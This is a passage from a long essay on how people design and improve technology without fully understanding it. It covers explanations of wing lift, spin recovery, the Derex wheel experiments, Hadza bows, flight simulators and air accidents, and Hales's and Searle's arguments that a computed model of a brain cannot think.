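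The explanation wrongly assumes that the two streams have to meet at the back of the wing. The air above a lifting wing normally gets there first. The explanation also gives far too little lift. If the upper surface of the 1.5-metre wing were 2 per cent longer than the lower one, then by this account air that passed below at 10 metres per second would pass above at 10.2. The pressure difference would be about 2.4 newtons per square metre, compared with 24 in the earlier example, where the speeds were 11 and 9. A thin sheet like Lilienthal's test surfaces has almost the same length above and below, so the explanation implies that it should hardly lift.

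Two other explanations are correct but incomplete. One starts from pressure, as above, but uses the real speeds of the air. The other starts from Isaac Newton's laws and says that the wing pushes air down, so the air pushes the wing up. Both describe the same force, though supporters of each often treat the other as a mistake. A pressure difference of 24 newtons per square metre over 1.5 square metres gives 36 newtons for each metre of span, the same as the circulation formula gave.

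It is harder to explain why the air speeds up over the top of the wing. Explanations based on pressure usually start from the speeds without accounting for them, and Newton's laws don't explain how a wing pulls down air that is well above it. Speed and pressure depend on each other throughout the flow, so neither can be singled out as the cause of the other. The reviewer in Flying concludes that pilots don't understand lift and "merely talk about it". That is too pessimistic if understanding means being able to predict what a wing will do, but more reasonable if it means having a short chain of causes that someone can follow without mathematics, since there may not be one.

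Designers don't have to settle whether lift is better explained by Newton's laws or by pressure differences, because none of their decisions depends on the answer. They calculate the flow from equations that both sides accept, and check the result in a wind tunnel and then in flight. Engineers who prefer different explanations will get the same lift for the same wing.

### What pilots know

Pilots need yet another kind of knowledge. In the Chicago lecture, Wilbur compared learning to fly with learning to ride a difficult horse. A person can study the horse safely from a fence, but most good riders learn by getting on. He estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and thought a lack of practice was the main reason nobody had yet solved the problem of flight.

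The Wrights wanted an aeroplane that a pilot could balance "by reflex action, just as a bicycle is", whereas other inventors tried to build aeroplanes that balanced themselves. The Wrights wrote this in a 1908 magazine article, quoted in 50skyshades' *The untold story of how bicycle design led to the invention of the airplane*.

Wilbur Wright asked dozens of cyclists how they turned left, and almost all said that they turned the handlebar to the left. A cyclist actually turns it slightly to the right first. The wheels move out to the right from under the rider, the bicycle leans left, and then the rider steers into the turn. When Wilbur pressed them, some agreed that they did this. Their false belief had done no harm because they didn't rely on it when they rode.

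In a spin, one wing drops, the nose falls, and the aeroplane rotates as it descends. A pilot who sees the ground ahead naturally pulls back on the stick to raise the nose. This is correct in ordinary flight, but in the early years of flying, pilots who did it in a spin usually died. In August 1912 Wilfred Parke, a British naval officer, got into a spin in front of witnesses on Salisbury Plain. Pulling back did nothing, so as a last resort he turned the rudder hard against the rotation, and the aeroplane came out of the spin about 50 feet above the ground. Parke could describe what he had done, but he could not explain why it had worked.

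During the war, instructors began to teach a recovery method. In 1917 the physicist Frederick Lindemann, who had learned to fly to do such experiments himself, repeatedly put an aeroplane into a spin and noted the instrument readings on the way down. The airspeed stayed low and steady, so the aeroplane was stalled rather than diving. The wing on the inside of the spin meets the air at a steeper angle than the other, and beyond the stall a steeper angle means less lift and more drag, so that wing keeps dropping and the aeroplane keeps rotating. Pulling the stick back holds the wings at the steep angle. The pilot has to stop the rotation with the rudder and then push the stick forward, towards the ground, so that the air flows smoothly over the wings again.

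A pilot can follow this procedure without knowing why it works, and has no time to think about that in a spin. Designers need to understand the reasons because the procedure fails on some aeroplanes. If the tailplane shields the rudder from the air, or too much weight is near the back, the aeroplane may keep spinning even when the pilot does everything correctly. By the 1930s, engineers in Britain and the United States were dropping small models into vertical wind tunnels to find such designs before pilots encountered the problem in flight.

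## Improving a device without understanding it

Smeaton and the Wrights improved their machines by testing changes and keeping the ones that worked. They also thought hard about causes, so we can't tell from history how far testing alone would have taken them. Psychologists and anthropologists have tried to find out in the laboratory by having people improve a simple device and then checking how well they understand it.

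### Copying or reasoning

These experiments are part of a debate about how early humans developed tools as good as bows and kayaks. One answer, the cognitive niche hypothesis, is that humans reason about cause and effect far better than other animals do. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, supporters of this hypothesis think people usually invent and refine a tool within a single lifetime, and need causal understanding both to do this and to pass the tool on.

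Supporters of the cultural niche hypothesis think a good bow is too complicated for anyone to work out. Suppose a hunter copies his uncle's bow, makes the limbs slightly thicker by accident, and finds that it shoots farther. His neighbours copy his bow rather than someone else's because he brings home more meat. After hundreds of such accidents, the group may have excellent bows without anybody knowing why they are shaped as they are.

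People could both reason about a device and copy it. Reasoning could make useful changes more common, and copying could preserve them. The two sides mainly disagree about how much a device can improve when the people improving it understand it no better than their predecessors did.

### A wheel with four weights

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment conducted in Lille, France. The device was a four-spoked wheel that rolled on its axle one metre down a pair of sloping rails. Each spoke carried a weight of about 100 grams, which could sit at any of 12 positions. The aim was to get the wheel to the bottom as fast as possible.

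One of the two things that determine the wheel's speed is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to get the wheel spinning. A weight adds to this in proportion to the square of its distance from the centre, so weights near the hub make a faster wheel. Moving a weight from the innermost position, 6.5 centimetres from the centre, to the outermost, at 37.3 centimetres, multiplied its contribution by about 33.

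The second is the position of the centre of mass. If the top weight sits farther out than the others, the wheel starts off top-heavy, and the weight helps to turn it as it falls. But moving a weight outwards also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the fastest wheels balance the two effects. One good design has three weights near the hub and the top one farther out.

Seventy students took part in 14 chains of five. Each student chose the positions on a computer, watched the wheel roll, and had five tries. The next student in the chain saw the last two settings and their speeds. Students earned more if their own wheels were fast and if the next student's first two wheels were fast, so they had a reason to pass on good settings. After the five tries, each student saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five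 in centre of mass.

The average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the wheel's descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The best possible speed was about 154 metres an hour, so the fifth students had closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap. Yet the average test score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

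"They had no clue about why it works," Derex said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. That is a little too strong. The test offered three answers, "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", so random guessing would have scored about 3.3. The students understood something about the wheel, but the fifth student in a chain seemed to understand no more than the first. Even this is uncertain. The team's estimate of the change per student ranged from −0.34 to +0.25 points, so understanding could have risen by as much as a point over the four steps from first student to fifth.

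### Passing on a theory

Derex's team also ran 14 chains in which each student wrote a short theory for the next one by completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Test scores hardly changed either, although the last students in these chains did slightly better than the last students in the others.

Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who received one, 15 read only that the weights should be close to the hub, 17 read only something correct about the centre of mass, and six read a theory that covered both. The other 18 received theories that mentioned neither.

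The theories strongly affected what students tried. Students who read about keeping the weights close to the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on the test questions about inertia, and worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who read about the centre of mass built lopsided wheels and had the opposite test results.

A theory might limit what people learn by limiting what they try, which is a simpler explanation than that it makes them ignore evidence against it. Some students who had received no theory also happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too understood inertia better than the centre of mass. They couldn't learn what a lopsided wheel does because they never tried one. Similarly, a cook who followed Liebig always seared the meat first, and so never found out what searing it at the end would do.

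The students had only two things to learn, so knowing more about one made up for knowing less about the other. Derex's team expects partial theories to do more harm when a device has many features, because understanding one of them would not compensate for neglecting all the rest, but they didn't test this. They also learned little about the value of a good theory, since only six people received one. Those six built compact wheels with slightly more weight on one side, which is roughly the best design according to the physics. Mokyr argued that people improve a technique faster when they have reliable knowledge about it. The experiment doesn't count against him, because the students mostly had unreliable knowledge.

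### The reply from Lyon

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, and his colleagues were writing an article in favour of reasoning when the Lille results came out. In a blog post, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they describe noticing after a couple of weeks that "no difference" was never the right answer to any of the ten questions. Students who assumed that the three answers would come up equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time, and so lost about a third of the marks regardless of what they knew.

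This is a real flaw, but it probably can't explain the whole result. If students chose "no difference" for a third of the questions, and their accuracy on the rest rose from 70 to 85 per cent along the chain, their scores would have risen from about 4.7 to 5.7 rather than from 7 to 8.5. The flaw would shrink a genuine improvement by a third and make it harder to detect in 14 chains, but it wouldn't turn the improvement into a slight decline.

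Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) built their own wheel and repeated much of the experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. They wrote two new tests of 24 questions, each question with four possible answers and no "no difference" option. They also added a control group who took the tests without having worked on the wheel. This time, understanding rose along the chains as the wheels got faster. People who had worked on the wheel, even those who had received nothing from a predecessor, understood it better than the control group.

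Osiurak and his colleagues conclude that improvement depends on technical reasoning, the ability to reason about physical objects, even if people can't put that reasoning into words. Speed and understanding rose together, but that doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. A student who inherits a fast wheel can see that three of the weights are close to the hub and work out why that might help. In that case, she understands more because the wheel has improved.

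Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues addressed copying more directly in their next experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022). They gave participants only partial or degraded information about their predecessors' work. If people improve a device only by copying it faithfully and keeping lucky changes, poor information should make improvement much harder. People who can reason should be able to fill in what is missing. The device still improved, understanding rose again, and the solutions became more alike along the chains.

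That is better evidence for reasoning than the 2021 result, but people can also fill in missing information by trial and error. If a few settings are much faster than the rest, participants who keep whatever rolls fastest will also end up with similar wheels.

### What counts as understanding

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks the debate suffers from unclear terms. Her paper *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* responds to a review article by Osiurak and two colleagues, but her criticism also applies to the wheel experiments. She points out that the three sometimes treat technical reasoning as ordinary reasoning about physical things, and sometimes as a special way of thinking. If it is ordinary reasoning, their evidence shows only that present-day people in Western cultures tend to think when they use tools, which explains little about how tools came to improve.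 If it is a special way of thinking, it may have evolved together with tools, but she finds that they have implied this without demonstrating it.

Heyes is equally critical of researchers who emphasize copying. They usually define it by its results, as one person doing something and another then doing the same, and leave open what goes on in the copier's mind. She thinks they need to say more about this before they can answer Osiurak's group.

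A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), built the wheel in Sweden for *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They divided 90 people recruited at the University of Gothenburg into 18 chains, and participants in every chain passed on written theories. In some chains the experimenter also asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked. In others, participants passed on their two best settings instead of their last two. Neither change made much difference.

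Högberg and colleagues measured understanding by testing participants on the ten pairs of wheels from Lille, without the "no difference" option, and by marking the written theories out of four. The theories improved by about 0.4 points per person over the first four places in the chain, and people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the pairs rose only slightly and had no clear relation to the speed of the wheels or to the quality of the theories.

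The team's explanation is that participants had practised building wheels, while the test asked them to compare wheels. This is odd, because choosing what to try next involves comparing a wheel you have just seen with one nobody has built yet. A better explanation might be that people learned something narrower than the test measured. Someone late in a chain works with wheels that are already fast, and may learn that moving the top weight in by two positions would be a mistake. That is causal understanding, but only within the range she has tried, and it may not help her compare two slow wheels unlike any she has built.

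The improvement in the theories is also hard to interpret. Each participant could read the previous theory and pass on a better version, so people may have been copying good theories as well as good wheels. Both would then improve along the chain, even if the theories didn't help anyone build a better wheel.

### Twenty-five tries among 20,736 settings

Each of the wheel's four weights can sit in 12 positions, so there are 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. A chain of five people could try only 25 of them, or about one in 830, yet they came close to the best speed. This might suggest that they understood the wheel.

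The search was easier than the number of possible settings suggests. Picking 25 settings at random would give a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of hitting at least one of the fastest 5 per cent, and a 22 per cent chance of hitting one of the fastest 1 per cent. Moving a weight by one position usually changes the speed only a little, so a person who finds a fairly good wheel can look for a better one by making small changes. But a good wheel helped the next student only if it was among the last two settings, so somebody had to recognize it and go back to it.

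In both kinds of chain in Lille, the students mostly built wheels whose centre of mass was in the middle or towards the upper right, where it helps the wheel to accelerate, so they weren't searching at random. Olivier Morin, who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American, "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques." Derex's team agrees that the students' intuitions speeded up the improvement, but couldn't say where those intuitions came from. Having studied physics or engineering made no difference to students' test scores, but everyone had handled wheels and weights since childhood.

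All of the students in the Lille experiment began with a rough sense of what might work, so the experiment didn't test improvement without any causal understanding. Many couldn't have stated this rough sense, and it was too crude to get them many marks on the test, but it ruled out many bad wheels. Derex and his colleagues found that the wheels could improve without the students' understanding improving.

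Testing what copying can do by itself requires a task about which nobody can have useful intuitions. Two more recent experiments, with 900 participants in all, compared a physical task, a task with a similar causal structure but no physical objects, and a task with no causal structure to discover. People's results improved along the chains even in the third task, where there was nothing to understand and they can only have improved by keeping what scored well. This shows that retention can be enough for some improvement, but not that it caused most of the improvement in the physical task, where people had something to reason about.

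In the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) treats it as an open question whether improvement over generations depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

### Bow makers in Tanzania

Students in a laboratory spend about half an hour on a device they have never seen before. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood instead studied how well people understand a tool they depend on, the bow that the Hadza of northern Tanzania use for hunting. Over 95 per cent of Hadza men own a bow, and boys as young as three begin imitating the men who make them.

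Harris and Wood interviewed 64 bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. According to Arizona State University, they asked how changing a feature of the bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. These features included draw weight, the force needed to pull the string back, and brace height, the distance between the string and the bow when nobody is pulling the string.

Bow makers face many trade-offs, including the choice of brace height, the distance from the grip to the string at rest. The string pushes the arrow only from full draw to roughly its resting position. If a greater brace height shortens this distance by a tenth and the pull stays the same, the arrow gets about a tenth less energy. Its speed depends on the square root of the energy, so it flies about 5 per cent slower. But the bow is usually quieter, which matters if the animal can hear it. Increasing the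 draw weight makes the arrow faster, but it also makes the bow harder to pull and strains the wood more.

The bow makers understood some, but not all, of the trade-offs that engineers have measured. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than an attempt to improve the bow's performance. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and the researchers found no evidence that some individuals knew significantly more than the rest. A reputation as a skilled bow maker doesn't seem to depend on unusual knowledge of how bows work.

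Knowledge didn't increase with age, perhaps because even the youngest bow maker in the study, who was 15, could already have learned most of what experience teaches. He may have been making bows for a decade. The questions also required an answer in words or a prediction about an isolated change. A man who removes a little more wood because the limb feels too stiff may know something that such questions don't test, as Ryle would have pointed out.

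The interviews are good evidence that people can make excellent bows, and teach others to make them, with only partial causal understanding. They are weaker evidence about how the bows became excellent, because today's makers inherited a design that already worked. The people who first improved it may have understood less than today's makers about the feature they were changing, or they may have understood more and their descendants kept the shape but forgot the reason. Harris doesn't think the two hypotheses exclude each other, and says the team found some features of the bows and arrows that makers were more likely to understand.

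### Devices with more parts

Derex and his colleagues chose a wheel with only two relevant properties partly out of caution. They argue that if students can't understand even this wheel, people are unlikely to understand a bow. In an earlier study by Boyd and Derex, participants built virtual totem poles and had to make tools that made other tools. As the task became more complicated, people who could learn from others had a greater advantage over people who worked alone.

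This suggests that copying becomes more important as devices become more complicated. Reasoning need not become less important, since people can also think about what they learn from others. *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, by Derex and his co-authors, makes the more modest claim that Osiurak's side neglects how much time and energy it would take to acquire skills without learning from others. Someone can accept this claim and still think that reasoning helps.

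*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a basket-making experiment, suggests that someone who finds a simple tool may be able to work out how to make it, but that this is much less likely when the steps are hard to infer from the finished product. Someone looking at a tortilla, for example, couldn't tell that the cook had boiled the maize with lime.

Adding features also makes blind search much harder. Ten adjustable features instead of four, with 12 settings each, would give about 62 billion combinations. Durand could test propellers systematically only because a rule reduced the number of tests he needed.

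Trial and error is harder when the best setting for one part depends on another. An arrow bends as it leaves a traditional wooden bow, and has to bend by the right amount to pass the handle and fly straight. A stronger bow bends it more. A hunter who makes his bow stronger but keeps his old arrows may start to miss, and a hunter who makes stiffer arrows but keeps his old bow may miss too. Each would go back to what he had before, although the stronger bow and the stiffer arrow together might be better than either man's original equipment. Someone who knows that arrows bend has a reason to change both. Someone who only keeps what works would have to make both changes at once by luck, or get the arrows from one neighbour and the bow from another.

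The weights on the wheel also affect one another, but only mildly. Each test took half a minute and gave a clear number, whereas a bow maker has to judge a change from shots that also depend on the wind, the arrow and his own aim. If a change makes the bow break after a year instead of three, he may not connect the break to the change. Högberg and colleagues add that the participants moved sliders on a screen and never handled the weights. Some were surprised to find a real wheel in the room.

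The experimenters had also limited students to moving the four weights, so they couldn't remove a spoke, make the axle thicker or replace the wheel. The wheel experiments are therefore about tuning a device that somebody else invented, as Smeaton's engine tests were. Derex suggests that continuing to produce new kinds of things may require more demanding abilities, such as setting new goals, combining ideas and reasoning by analogy.

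## Whether a flight simulator shows that a computer cannot think

The experimenters used a real wheel, but they could instead have calculated its speed from the positions of the weights. Participants would have seen nearly the same numbers, but no wheel would have rolled. Hales thinks that a computer running a model of thinking doesn't think, just as his trainee pilot's simulator doesn't fly. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what simulators do and leave out.

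### How a simulator works

Edwin Link, whose family made organs and player pianos in Binghamton, New York, built his first flight trainer in the late 1920s. It was a short wooden fuselage on a pivot, with organ bellows underneath. When the pilot moved the stick, valves opened, a pump sucked air out of some of the bellows, and the fuselage tipped. Link, who could fly, adjusted the trainer until it felt right. The US Army bought several in 1934, after a number of its pilots had died carrying mail in bad weather, and hundreds of thousands of airmen used later versions during the Second World War. Link's first trainer imitated how an aeroplane feels to the pilot without solving any equations.

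A modern simulator calculates what the aeroplane would do. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Read the positions of the stick, pedals and throttles.
2. Look up the aerodynamic coefficients for the current speed, angle and flap setting in a set of tables.
3. Calculate the forces on the aeroplane and how strongly they turn it.
4. Use Newton's laws to work out its new speed, direction and position.
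5. Update the instruments, the view outside and the tilt of the cabin.

Suppose a 60-tonne airliner with 125 square metres of wing is flying at 120 metres per second near the ground. The table gives a lift coefficient of 0.50 when the wing meets the air at 4° and 0.60 at 5°, so at 4.6° the program uses 0.56. In the modern form of the equation, the lift is

½ × air density × speed² × wing area × coefficient

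½ × 1.2 × 120² × 125 × 0.56 ≈ 605,000 newtons

This exceeds the aeroplane's weight by about 16,000 newtons, enough to accelerate it upwards at 0.27 metres per second squared. If the program runs 60 times a second, it adds 4.5 millimetres per second to the rate of climb on each run.

A flight simulator's aerodynamic coefficients come largely from wind tunnels and test flights. The simulator can therefore reproduce a wing's lift without containing an explanation of it, much as the Wrights could calculate lift without being able to explain it.

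The cabin stands on six legs that can extend only a metre or two, so it can't accelerate for long. During a simulated take-off it moves forward briefly and then tips slowly backwards, while the pilot still sees a level runway. Her weight presses her back into the seat, and she mistakes this for acceleration. A tilt of about 12° imitates an acceleration one-fifth that of gravity. A modern simulator calculates the aeroplane's motion but, like Link's trainer, only imitates how it feels.

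Simulator training is good enough that some experienced airline pilots qualify on a new type of aeroplane entirely in a simulator and carry passengers the first time they fly the real one. These pilots learn to fly the aeroplane even though their simulated flights are not real flights.

### Flight 587 and the stall

A simulator can also teach pilots things that are true only in the simulator. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, took off from New York and flew into turbulence in the wake of another jet. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard one way and then the other several times. The tail fin and rudder broke off and fell into Jamaica Bay, and the aeroplane crashed into a residential area about a mile away, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2004). The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

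Peter Katz, who publishes a newsletter on accident investigations, explains that the NTSB blamed the fin's failure on the loads from the first officer's unnecessary rudder movements, not on the turbulence. The agency also considered the design of the rudder system and the airline's training to be contributing factors.

The training included an exercise in which wake turbulence rolled the simulated aeroplane into a steep bank. According to Airbus's account, given in a post on a pilots' forum, *American Airlines, Airbus Position for Flight 587 Final Hearing*, the instructor pressed a button that disabled the pilot's roll controls, the simulator rolled the aeroplane, and control returned gradually once the bank was large. Airbus had an obvious interest in faulting the airline, but the investigators also criticized the exercise. They found that it could have given the first officer an exaggerated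 idea of wake turbulence and could have taught him ways of using the controls that would have a very different effect in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reproduces their findings in *AA587 findings* (2022).

A pilot doing the exercise would have found that small corrections did nothing, because the simulator was programmed that way. The NTSB's investigators said only that the exercise "could have" misled him, and nobody can say how much the simulator contributed. The investigators also found that he tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and that the ground school encouraged pilots to use the rudder without explaining how the pedals behave at higher speeds.

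Training simulators usually calculate how an aeroplane moves but not the strain on its fin. A pilot who stamps on the left and right rudder pedals in turn may get a rough ride, but the simulated fin can't break unless a programmer has included a rule for it.

Stalls were a more general problem for simulators. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much while approaching Buffalo, New York. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled back on the controls instead of pushing forward. The aeroplane stalled and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. At the time, airline pilots practised mainly up to the first warning of a stall. Manufacturers had few measurements beyond that point, and simulated aeroplanes often stalled more gently than real ones, which may suddenly drop a wing.

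In 2013 the FAA required airlines to train pilots in full stalls, and in 2016 it required the simulators used for this training to have better stall models, covering angles of attack up to 10 degrees beyond the stall. Because measurements were still scarce, the FAA also wanted a pilot who knew how the aeroplane stalls to try the simulator and judge whether its stall was realistic.

These cases support part of Hales's argument. A model contains only what its makers put into it, and it may go wrong outside the tested range, so a model of a brain could leave out something that matters. But the FAA dealt with the stall by asking for better models. If a model of a brain went wrong because something was missing, its makers could likewise try to add it. Hales still needs to show that even a perfect model wouldn't think.

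### From computed fire to computed thought

His argument in The Conversation has roughly these steps:

1. A computed fire doesn't burn anything, and a computed flight goes nowhere.
2. The same is true in the rest of science: a computed model of a natural process is never the process itself.
3. Thinking is a natural process that happens in brains.
4. A program for general intelligence is a computed model of thinking.
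5. Nobody should therefore expect such a program to think.

No one disputes the first step. Hales bases the strongest version of the second on how scientists behave. They never expect a model to be the thing it models except when that thing is a mind, and he calls the expectation in that case "without precedent in science". The lack of precedent is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it isn't proof, since a process could be the first exception if it differs from fire and flight in the right way.

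He also points out that computers had failed to produce general intelligence since the 1950s. In 2012 that was reasonable evidence that they couldn't, though the work might simply have been unfinished. The performance of AI systems since then has weakened that evidence.

A year earlier, Hales had argued in *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature* (2011) that people can simulate a scientist only if they already know everything, and that the simulation would then be pointless. A flight simulator does need its tables in advance, but a program can contain rules for learning without containing what it will learn. Similarly, the makers of a pocket calculator didn't need to know the answer to every sum it would be given.

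### Searle's storm

The philosopher John Searle made a similar comparison in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He wrote that nobody thinks a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us drenched, and asked why anyone would think a simulation of understanding understands anything. He added that nobody expects to get milk or sugar by simulating lactation or photosynthesis.

The storm illustrates Searle's view, but his main argument is a thought experiment called the Chinese room. He imagines himself in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rules to write answers that a native speaker might have given, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

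Searle and Hales both think a computer lacks something physical that brains have, but Hales also expects computers to fall short in what they can do. An AI system that answers questions brilliantly therefore counts against Hales but not against Searle, who assumes from the start that the answers from his room are perfect.

The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even though the man inside doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and he would still not understand Chinese. People disagree about whether this answer succeeds. Comparing the computer to a simulated storm can't settle the dispute. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a computer that simulates arithmetic does arithmetic, so the comparison works only if understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic.

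### Sums, chess and forest fires

A computer that simulates a pocket calculator produces the same real sums as the calculator, and a game of chess played by a computer is real chess. Hales accepts this in practice, since he counts Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as a success for AI. In these cases the result is information, which a computer can produce. The result of a fire is heat, and a computer model of fire produces only a description of heat.

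In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for telling such cases apart. The test is whether a property remains when the system changes but its parts still affect one another in the same pattern. One can move the system, stretch it, or swap small parts for others that do the same job. Flying fails the test because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same pattern of causes inside it. Digestion also fails, because if you gradually replace the stomach and its contents with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, eventually no food gets broken down.

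Chalmers argues that most mental properties do survive simulation. On his view, a state is a belief or a memory because of what causes it and what it causes. Learning is whatever lets past events change later behaviour in the right way, so a machine with the right pattern of causes would really learn. He concludes that a computer could have a mind if its parts affected one another in the same pattern as the parts of a brain. His argument doesn't apply to AI programs in general, because a program can get the same answers as a brain without sharing that pattern.

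In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz (2026) uses a simple model of a forest fire to work out how a simulation differs from the real thing. The forest is a grid of cells, each containing 0 for bare ground, 1 for a tree or 2 for a burning tree. At every step, a tree next to a burning tree catches fire, and a burning tree becomes bare ground. Nothing burns when the model runs on a laptop, because each number is a pattern of electric charges in memory.

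Students could also act this out with candles on a chessboard, lighting and removing them according to the rules. The flames would be real, but the students would be spreading them. If they used matches standing close enough to light one another, the fire would spread by itself. Brinz therefore counts the matches as a duplicate of the forest fire in the respects this model covers, though they wouldn't duplicate its smoke or its effect on deer. An artificial heart likewise duplicates a heart's pumping, while a small heart printed from human cells duplicates its tissue but can't pump.

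Whether something counts as a duplicate therefore depends on which properties matter. Brinz says the material doesn't matter for a computation. For example, an electronic circuit that signals "yes" only when both of its inputs are "yes" has a magnetic equivalent that does the same job.

But Brinz denies that an ordinary computer duplicates the computation in a network of neurons. In his view, if a connection becomes 50 per cent stronger, some physical quantity in a duplicate must also increase by 50 per cent. A computer stores the connection's strength as a binary number, so a few charges switch on or off and no physical quantity grows in proportion. This distinction may matter to someone who wants to know what kind of machine the brain is, but it matters less to someone who wants the answer, since a calculator adds correctly even though its charges don't grow in proportion to the numbers.

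A supporter of Searle could object that the calculator only seems to add. The charges in its memory represent numbers because people read them that way, and the same charges in the forest-fire program could equally represent a disease spreading among people.

This objection is stronger against a desk calculator than against a computer that controls something. Engineers often test an autopilot by connecting the real flight computer to a simulated aeroplane. Although the simulated aeroplane doesn't fly, the autopilot does its normal work, and the same box can then go into a real aeroplane and hold it level without anyone reading its numbers. If thinking is more like the autopilot's work than like flying, a computer can think. Searle could accept all this, because the autopilot still might not understand anything.

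### The burner, the aeroplane and the computer

Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, challenged Hales's comparison in an online discussion in July 2019. Hales had divided science into three categories. Nature includes fire, birds and brains. Replications, such as gas burners and aeroplanes, produce the same processes artificially. Computed models include flight simulators and, according to Hales, every AI program.

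Mahoney replied that people had developed burners and aeroplanes without computer simulation. He therefore argued that the computer should be compared with the brain, just as the aeroplane is compared with the bird. He added that electric heaters and hot-air balloons work without resembling anything in nature.

This is the most direct challenge to Hales's fourth step. A chess program doesn't have to model a grandmaster's brain, any more than a balloon has to model a bird. Many AI programs were never models of brains, except in a loose sense, so pointing out that models differ from what they model isn't enough to show that these programs can't think. But we can tell that a balloon flies because everyone agrees on what counts as flying. Mahoney's comparison assumes that we could recognize thinking just as well in a machine unlike a brain.

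Hales answered that people had explored models by computation long before electronic computers existed, when clerks did the arithmetic by hand. He added that physicists could calculate what the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, should be like, but still had to make some in a collider to show that it existed.

But he also conceded that, in the case of the brain, a computed model might turn out to be equivalent to a replication, though he said this would be unique in science and nobody had shown it. He denied ever saying that computers couldn't do the job, and said researchers would find out only by building both a model and a replication and comparing them. This position is much weaker, and much easier to defend, than the one in his article, which compares AI researchers to people who keep building flight simulators and wonder why they never reach London.

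### The chip

Hales wants the comparison to include a chip that reproduces the electromagnetic fields of brain tissue. When a neuron fires, charged atoms cross its membrane and create an electric field around it. Hales says on Bluesky that a single cell's field extends for millimetres, and that a cubic millimetre of tissue contains about 50,000 cells that produce such fields. The fields add together, so each cell sits in a field that its neighbours help to produce.

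Engineers have made artificial neurons for decades. In 1991 Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built a circuit that responded to a current with the same pattern of voltage spikes as a neuron from the cortex. Hales classes such "neuromorphic" chips with computers, because their designers start from a model of the neuron's voltages and build a circuit that behaves like the model. Such a circuit can match a neuron's voltages without producing the same fields.

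Hales and Ericson (2022) describe in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap* how designers would first calculate the fields on a computer and then have a factory make a chip that produces them, which they compare to the Wrights' building of aircraft. They say that factories can now make features as small as the job requires, about 5 nanometres, and report that they could find no example of anyone replicating the fields in this way. The abstract of *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* predicts that a large enough version would give off signals like those that doctors record from the scalp, and promises the first results from prototypes "over the coming years". In August 2025 Hales still described the artificial brain tissue as missing.

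The brain's electric fields may well affect how its neurons fire. In slices of rat brain, experimenters have found that weak electric fields can shift the timing of a neuron's spikes. Nobody knows how far thinking depends on this effect.

The design method is a problem for Hales because it relies on calculating the fields. If designers can calculate the fields accurately, they can also calculate how the fields change the timing of the spikes, and include this in a computer model. The model might run millions of times more slowly than the chip, so speed would be an excellent practical reason to build the chip. But the chip could do something that no computer could do even slowly only if the fields affected the neurons in some way that the calculation misses.

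The experiment that Hales proposed in 2019 would have the same problem. Testers would give a replicated brain and a computed one the same learning tasks without knowing which was which. The tests would start with single cells. If the computed one did equally well, the result would show that the missing physics didn't matter for those tasks. If it did worse, its makers might simply have left something out, as the makers of the early stall models did.

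### Performance and experience

Whether a machine can solve a new problem is a separate question from whether it is conscious, that is, whether being that machine feels like anything. Hales's argument is weakest when applied to problem-solving. The solution to a problem is information, whatever produced it, and people can check whether it is correct. A good route across London is no worse because the program that found it has never been there.

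The argument is stronger against the idea that the program is conscious. Hales and Ericson grant that a model of some part of the brain's signalling can transform information exactly as the brain seems to do, and they think the brain is the only case of this in nature. A kidney produces clean blood and a fire produces heat, but models of them don't. Hales and Ericson suggest that a model of the brain might similarly leave out conscious experience.

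This is a fair question, because nobody understands experience well enough to show that it is like a sum, which a computer can actually do, rather than like heat, which a simulation doesn't produce. Hales and Ericson also think that leaving out experience would remove whatever it contributes to the brain's work. If so, the loss should eventually affect performance in ways people could test. But if experience makes no difference to what a brain does, no test of behaviour could reveal that it was missing.

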